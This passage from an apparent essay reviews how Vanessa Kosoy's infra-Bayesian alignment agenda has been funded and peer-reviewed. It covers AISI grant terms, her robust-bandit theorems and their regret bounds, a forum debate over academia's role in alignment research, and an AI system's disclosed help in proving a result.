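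If so, the agenda passed a harder review than LTFF's. AISI received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101 after assessing each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then studied the full proposals, and 60 received funding, about 7.5% of applicants compared with LTFF's earlier 37%. Such reviewers could examine a research plan in far more depth than LTFF had, though they would still be judging a proposal, not finished proofs.

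The fund's terms also show why Kosoy needs an institution behind her. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires applicants to be based at a university, a non-profit or a company, so a freelance theorist could not apply. AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. At its earlier rate, CORAL spends about $33,000 a month, and someone has to cover wages until the money arrives, which is difficult for a charity with small reserves. Milestones are also awkward for mathematicians, who cannot promise to prove a theorem by a set date. They can promise a draft or a report on what failed, so much depends on whether AISI accepts these as milestones.

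The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, so a large one could pay for several years at CORAL's present size, but renewal is uncertain. AISI first said that a new round would open in the summer of 2026, but later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still expects to offer other academic grants. CORAL now reports on its own research and published an update at the end of 2025. It will have to find its next funding well before the end of 2027 if it wants to offer a new mathematician more than a short contract.

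## The university: degrees, peer review and the argument over academia

AISI's reviewers judge research plans, whereas university supervisors, examiners and journal referees mostly judge finished work. Kosoy has now put part of her agenda through academic review. She completed her master's thesis under Shai Shalev-Shwartz at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in May 2024. She is now a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, where she does the same research as she does for CORAL and ALTER.

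Moran's group looks like a good fit. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis leaves part of the world unspecified, and Moran and three others co-wrote the work on "partial concept classes", in which a hypothesis may answer "don't know". *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes this as the most notable earlier work on partial hypotheses.

The university was only one of Kosoy's sources of support. In the journal version of her thesis work, she acknowledges support from MIRI, Effective Ventures Foundation USA and a Hebrew University scholarship for outstanding students. Effective Ventures housed the LTFF, so its contribution was probably the LTFF grant.

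### How the bandit algorithm learns

The thesis deals with slot-machine problems in which each arm has a set of possible reward distributions. Theorists usually study two simpler versions. In a stochastic bandit, each arm has one fixed distribution. In an adversarial bandit, rewards can change in any way, but the proofs require either a limited number of arms or rewards that vary smoothly from one arm to the next. Kosoy requires only that the sets vary in a regular way between arms, and allows the reward distribution to change arbitrarily within each set.

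One of her examples is a town with three roads. The first runs from a residential area to the beach, the second from the same area to the cinema, and the third crosses both. Each day the town sets the traffic lights at the two crossings to keep waiting times down. The average number of outings and the average traffic on the third road are steady, but the town knows neither. The split between beach and cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights.

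In an invented example, outings average 0.8 and cross traffic averages 0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1. If every light is red for one minute and green for one minute, Kosoy's formula gives a total waiting time of 0.45 however residents split between the beach and the cinema. The town could instead give beachgoers 30 seconds of red and 90 of green, and cinemagoers the reverse. Waiting then falls to 0.36 if everyone goes to the beach but rises to 0.76 if everyone goes to the cinema. The equal setting is better by Kosoy's standard because its worst-case waiting time is lower.

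The town has to learn the two averages while it runs the lights. Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (short for "imprecise UCB"), does this in cycles:

1. The learner starts with every hypothesis in the class, here every possible pair of averages.
2. It picks the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the best arm under that hypothesis.
3. It repeats the arm and keeps a running average of the outcomes. It stops when √τ × g ≥ 2(Z + 1)η. Here τ is the number of pulls, g is how far the worst-fitting remaining hypothesis is from matching the average, Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis, and η controls how cautious the learner is.
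4. It discards every hypothesis that is further than η/√τ from matching the average, and goes back to step 2.

With Z = 10, η = 1 and g steady at 0.5, the learner pulls the arm 1,936 times. It then keeps only hypotheses within about 0.023 of the data, so the worst misfit has shrunk by a factor of 22.

The method works because the learner is optimistic. If the chosen hypothesis fits the outcomes, the learner is earning roughly the reward that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least as much as the true hypothesis guarantees, unless the learner has discarded the true one by mistake. If the chosen hypothesis fits badly, the learner loses some reward but can then eliminate a fixed fraction of the remaining volume of the hypothesis class, so there can't be many cycles in which it loses reward this way.

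The learner needs to see the traffic as well as the total waiting time. Kosoy's proof covers only hypotheses that fix certain averages exactly and leave everything else open. A slot machine that pays somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9 on average, and shows the player only the payout, doesn't meet that condition. Kosoy found that simple problems like this often have poor regret bounds.

### What the bounds guarantee

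Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kosoy proves that IUCB's expected regret over N rounds is at most:

R × Z² × W^(5/6) × √N / S + Z² × C

W is the number of conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome, and C is the range of the reward. R limits how wrong random noise can make the true hypothesis appear. S, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how a hypothesis cuts a flat slice through the region of possible average outcomes. S is close to 1 if the slice passes cleanly through the region and close to 0 if it only grazes the edge, where a small error in locating the slice matters a lot.

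Kosoy works out most of these numbers for a medical example. Each month a doctor sets the doses of several drugs for a patient with three possible symptoms, one of which is unpredictable. Five unknown numbers describe the patient, and encoding them takes ten dimensions. Here S = 1, R is at most 12, Z = 10 and W = 5, so the first term is about 4,600 × √N. If the reward has a range of 2, regret can never exceed 2N, and the bound only drops below that trivial limit after about 5.3 million months, or more than 400,000 years. IUCB may do far better than this worst-case guarantee, but no doctor could rely on the figure. For now, the theorem is useful because it shows that learning is possible and which quantities make it hard.

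In her thesis, Kosoy gives examples showing that any comparable bound must depend on both R and S. It isn't known whether W must appear too. The factor Z² is too large in at least one important case, ordinary linear bandits, where the best known methods achieve Z. The √N can't be improved, because linear bandits are a special case of Kosoy's problem and require it.

### From thesis to journal

Kosoy submitted the work to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in November 2024 and revised it in April 2025, and the journal published it in July. Eight months is quick for a 75-page article full of proofs, and it counts against the idea that peer review is always too slow for alignment research.

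The journal version adds a second guarantee to the one in the thesis. The original bound concerns average regret, which can be low even if there is a small chance of a very bad result. The new one limits the regret in all but a fraction δ of cases. Reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a million multiplies the main term by only about 1.4. Kosoy left the lower bounds out of the article and refers readers to the thesis for them.

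In her acknowledgements, Kosoy credits Shalev-Shwartz with important advice, especially on the need for examples, and Eran Malach with suggestions for the opening sections. She thanks Alex Appel, her colleague on the agenda, and her spouse, Marcus Ogren, for finding errors. Academic mentoring seems to have made the work easier for outsiders to read, while people close to her still did much of the checking before submission.

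The vocabulary also changed. On LessWrong, Kosoy announced the thesis under the title "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits". In the journal she writes of "imprecise" bandits, which connects the work to an established theory of imprecise probability. In later papers she and her co-authors call them "robust" bandits. The change is modest, but it lets a specialist recognise the problem without first reading years of forum posts.

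### Later papers and outside uptake

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory well beyond bandits. The paper appeared at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory. It covers reinforcement learning, where an action can change the situation the learner faces next. Kosoy had left that topic for future work when writing the bandit article.

Their main tool is a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which other theorists had devised to measure how hard a class of problems is to learn. A sensible learner should either get a high reward or learn something useful. The coefficient therefore measures how much reward the learner must risk losing under models that its observations can barely distinguish from its current beliefs.

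Appel and Kosoy had to redefine "barely distinguish" for hypotheses that are sets. In their version, a broad hypothesis can imitate a narrow one if the narrow set lies almost entirely inside the broad set, but the reverse need not hold. They also soften the cutoff, so a model at twice the permitted squared distance still counts at half weight. The resulting upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are enough to determine which classes of problem allow regret to grow like N raised to some power below 1.

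For linear bandits, they reduce the factor Z² to Z. For reinforcement learning with a small number of states, they replace an earlier bound that grew like N^(2/3) with one that grows like √N but depends more steeply on the number of states. Ignoring constants, with four actions and ten steps per episode, the new bound is better after about 40 episodes if there are 10 states, and after about 400 million if there are 100. The algorithm is also too slow to count as efficient.

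In June 2025 Kosoy announced another paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning*. It probably concerns a related problem in which each hypothesis allows several labels for an item and the learner has to guess any one of them. Kosoy and Pathak cite work on this problem by Kosoy and other researchers.

In the October 2026 paper, which addresses computing time, Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak prove that an efficient learner exists for linear problems in which the arms and outcomes each form a ball, the higher-dimensional version of a disc. Its regret grows like √N and its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

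They also show that this success is narrow, because several small changes make the problem NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient solution. One change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. Kosoy had called the simplex a natural case in her journal article, and the medical example, with its eight combinations of symptoms, is of this type. Eight combinations need not be hard for a computer to handle, but the difficulty can grow very quickly as the list gets longer. In another example, finding the best arm is easy for anyone who knows the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

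| Paper | Affiliations | Regret in linear bandits (main factors) | Efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, journal article, 2025 | Technion, ALTER | Z² × √N | Not studied |
| Appel and Kosoy, COLT, 2025 | CORAL, Technion | Z × √N | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026 | Technion, CORAL | √N, in a special case | Yes |

Pathak works at CORAL, which did not list him in 2025, so the team has since added a researcher. But the paper isn't evidence of outside uptake, because both its authors belong to the team that developed the theory. Better evidence would be a group with no ties to Kosoy using her definitions for its own purposes. Editors and referees have accepted the mathematics, which is a real achievement, but accepting a paper is a much smaller commitment than spending a year building on it.

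### What goes to referees and what stays on forums

So far, work on the agenda's narrower questions has reached journals and conferences more readily than work on its broad ones. Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism, which addresses a broad question, as three LessWrong posts in November 2021. The main post has 114 points, while the two posts containing the proofs have 9 each. Points are a crude measure, since a question she asked about skincare products has 120, but the gap suggests that many readers who liked the theory did not read the proofs.

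The split makes sense because a referee can check whether a new bandit algorithm has a better bound than known ones. Infra-Bayesian physicalism proposes its own definition of the problem, so a referee would first have to decide whether the definition is any good, and few academics have thought about it. However, one career is too little evidence to show whether journals would refuse such work.

A referee could accept both papers without believing that either would help to align a powerful AI. In the journal article, Kosoy motivates the theory with traffic lights and drug doses. In the other paper, she and Appel use a household robot, a self-driving car and an investment system. Specialists have now examined some of the mathematics, which supplies part of what LTFF lacked when it relied on references. But peer review does little to settle whether the agenda will matter, which was always the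 harder part of the fund's decision.

### The argument over academia

Kosoy's career came up in an earlier dispute about where alignment research belongs. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that independent research should be the exception, and that relying on independent researchers and institutes such as MIRI was a habit left over from the field's early days. The post granted that academia is bureaucratic, slow and too concerned with credentials, but said that universities provide mentoring and that the need to publish forces people to solve concrete problems instead of staying with high-level ideas.

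One commenter thought the incentives worked the other way, because academics have to publish and so study current machine-learning systems and pick subproblems they can finish fairly soon, without facing the core difficulty. This commenter wrote that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but "we need it in 10". Another reader suggested that the alignment community state the problems and academics solve them once they are well defined. Someone objected that independent researchers, "e.g. Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth", seemed to be making more progress on some concrete problems than anyone in academia.

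Her doctorate only partly weakens that example. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism with money from outside the universities, and physicalism came from the same period. Nothing in her later career suggests that a university would have paid for either at the start. But her work was never purely independent, since MIRI was already paying her, and it certainly isn't now, since the bandit theorems came out of a degree with a supervisor and a scholarship as well as outside grants.

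Kosoy's path fits the division of labour quite well, except that she has done both jobs herself. She stated the problems outside academia, then entered it and began solving the ones academics could recognise. If the division worked fully, other academics would be solving those problems too.

Her record also gives some support to the complaint about incentives. The refereed work is on well-defined problems, still some way from the questions about human values that make the agenda relevant to alignment. Even so, bandits are a natural place for any learning theorist to begin, and the COLT paper went on to a more general and difficult setting. She says the doctorate has not drawn her away from the agenda at all, but she may be unusually lucky. Another commenter expected most graduate students to get better mentoring in academia than elsewhere but to spend their time on irrelevant problems. A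 student whose supervisor had no interest in partial hypotheses could easily end up working on such problems.

In the most persuasive reply, a commenter said that founders and funders should decide case by case, based on the person's background and the project, and the post's writer agreed. The commenter also warned that a university given money for a chair in AI safety might just relabel its existing research. Paying for a particular professor's project would be safer, because a funder can assess it in advance. For Kosoy's agenda, that would mean finding a professor who wanted to supervise several students on it. A doctoral student is in a poor position to recruit others, and Pathak's only listed affiliation is CORAL, so the university has not yet done much about the shortage of theorists.

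### When AI helps to prove the theorem

A difficult published theorem has long been good evidence of its author's ability, but the 2026 paper shows how this is changing. Kosoy and Pathak disclose at the end that they proved the hardness results and a first, weaker bound mostly by themselves, with some help from GPT in finding literature. They then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound from N^(2/3) to √N. Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound on regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000.

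The improvement came from changing the algorithm. In the paper's first version, the learner plays each arm for a block of fixed length, even if the early outcomes show that something is wrong. In the better version, it checks after every round how far the outcomes differ from what it knows, and ends the block once the difference is large enough. This is the paper's main result, and it matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

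A funder cannot conclude from a theorem proved with AI help that its authors could have proved it alone. The theorem is still equally good evidence about the mathematics, since the correctness of a proof does not depend on who wrote it. It may even be better evidence for the agenda, because it shows that Kosoy's problems are precise enough for an AI system to make progress on them. Choosing the problem and recognising a useful answer were still largely the authors' work, but those skills are harder to see in a finished paper.

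Referees may have a harder time. AI models also drafted the paper's appendix proofs from the authors' notes, over many rounds of correction. If other theorists work the same way, long proofs will become much easier to produce, while expert readers will remain scarce. A supervisor who meets a student every week can ask her to explain a step at the board and see whether she understands it. An anonymous referee with a 75-page manuscript cannot, so a degree supervisor's assessment may become a better guide to a young theorist's ability than her publications.
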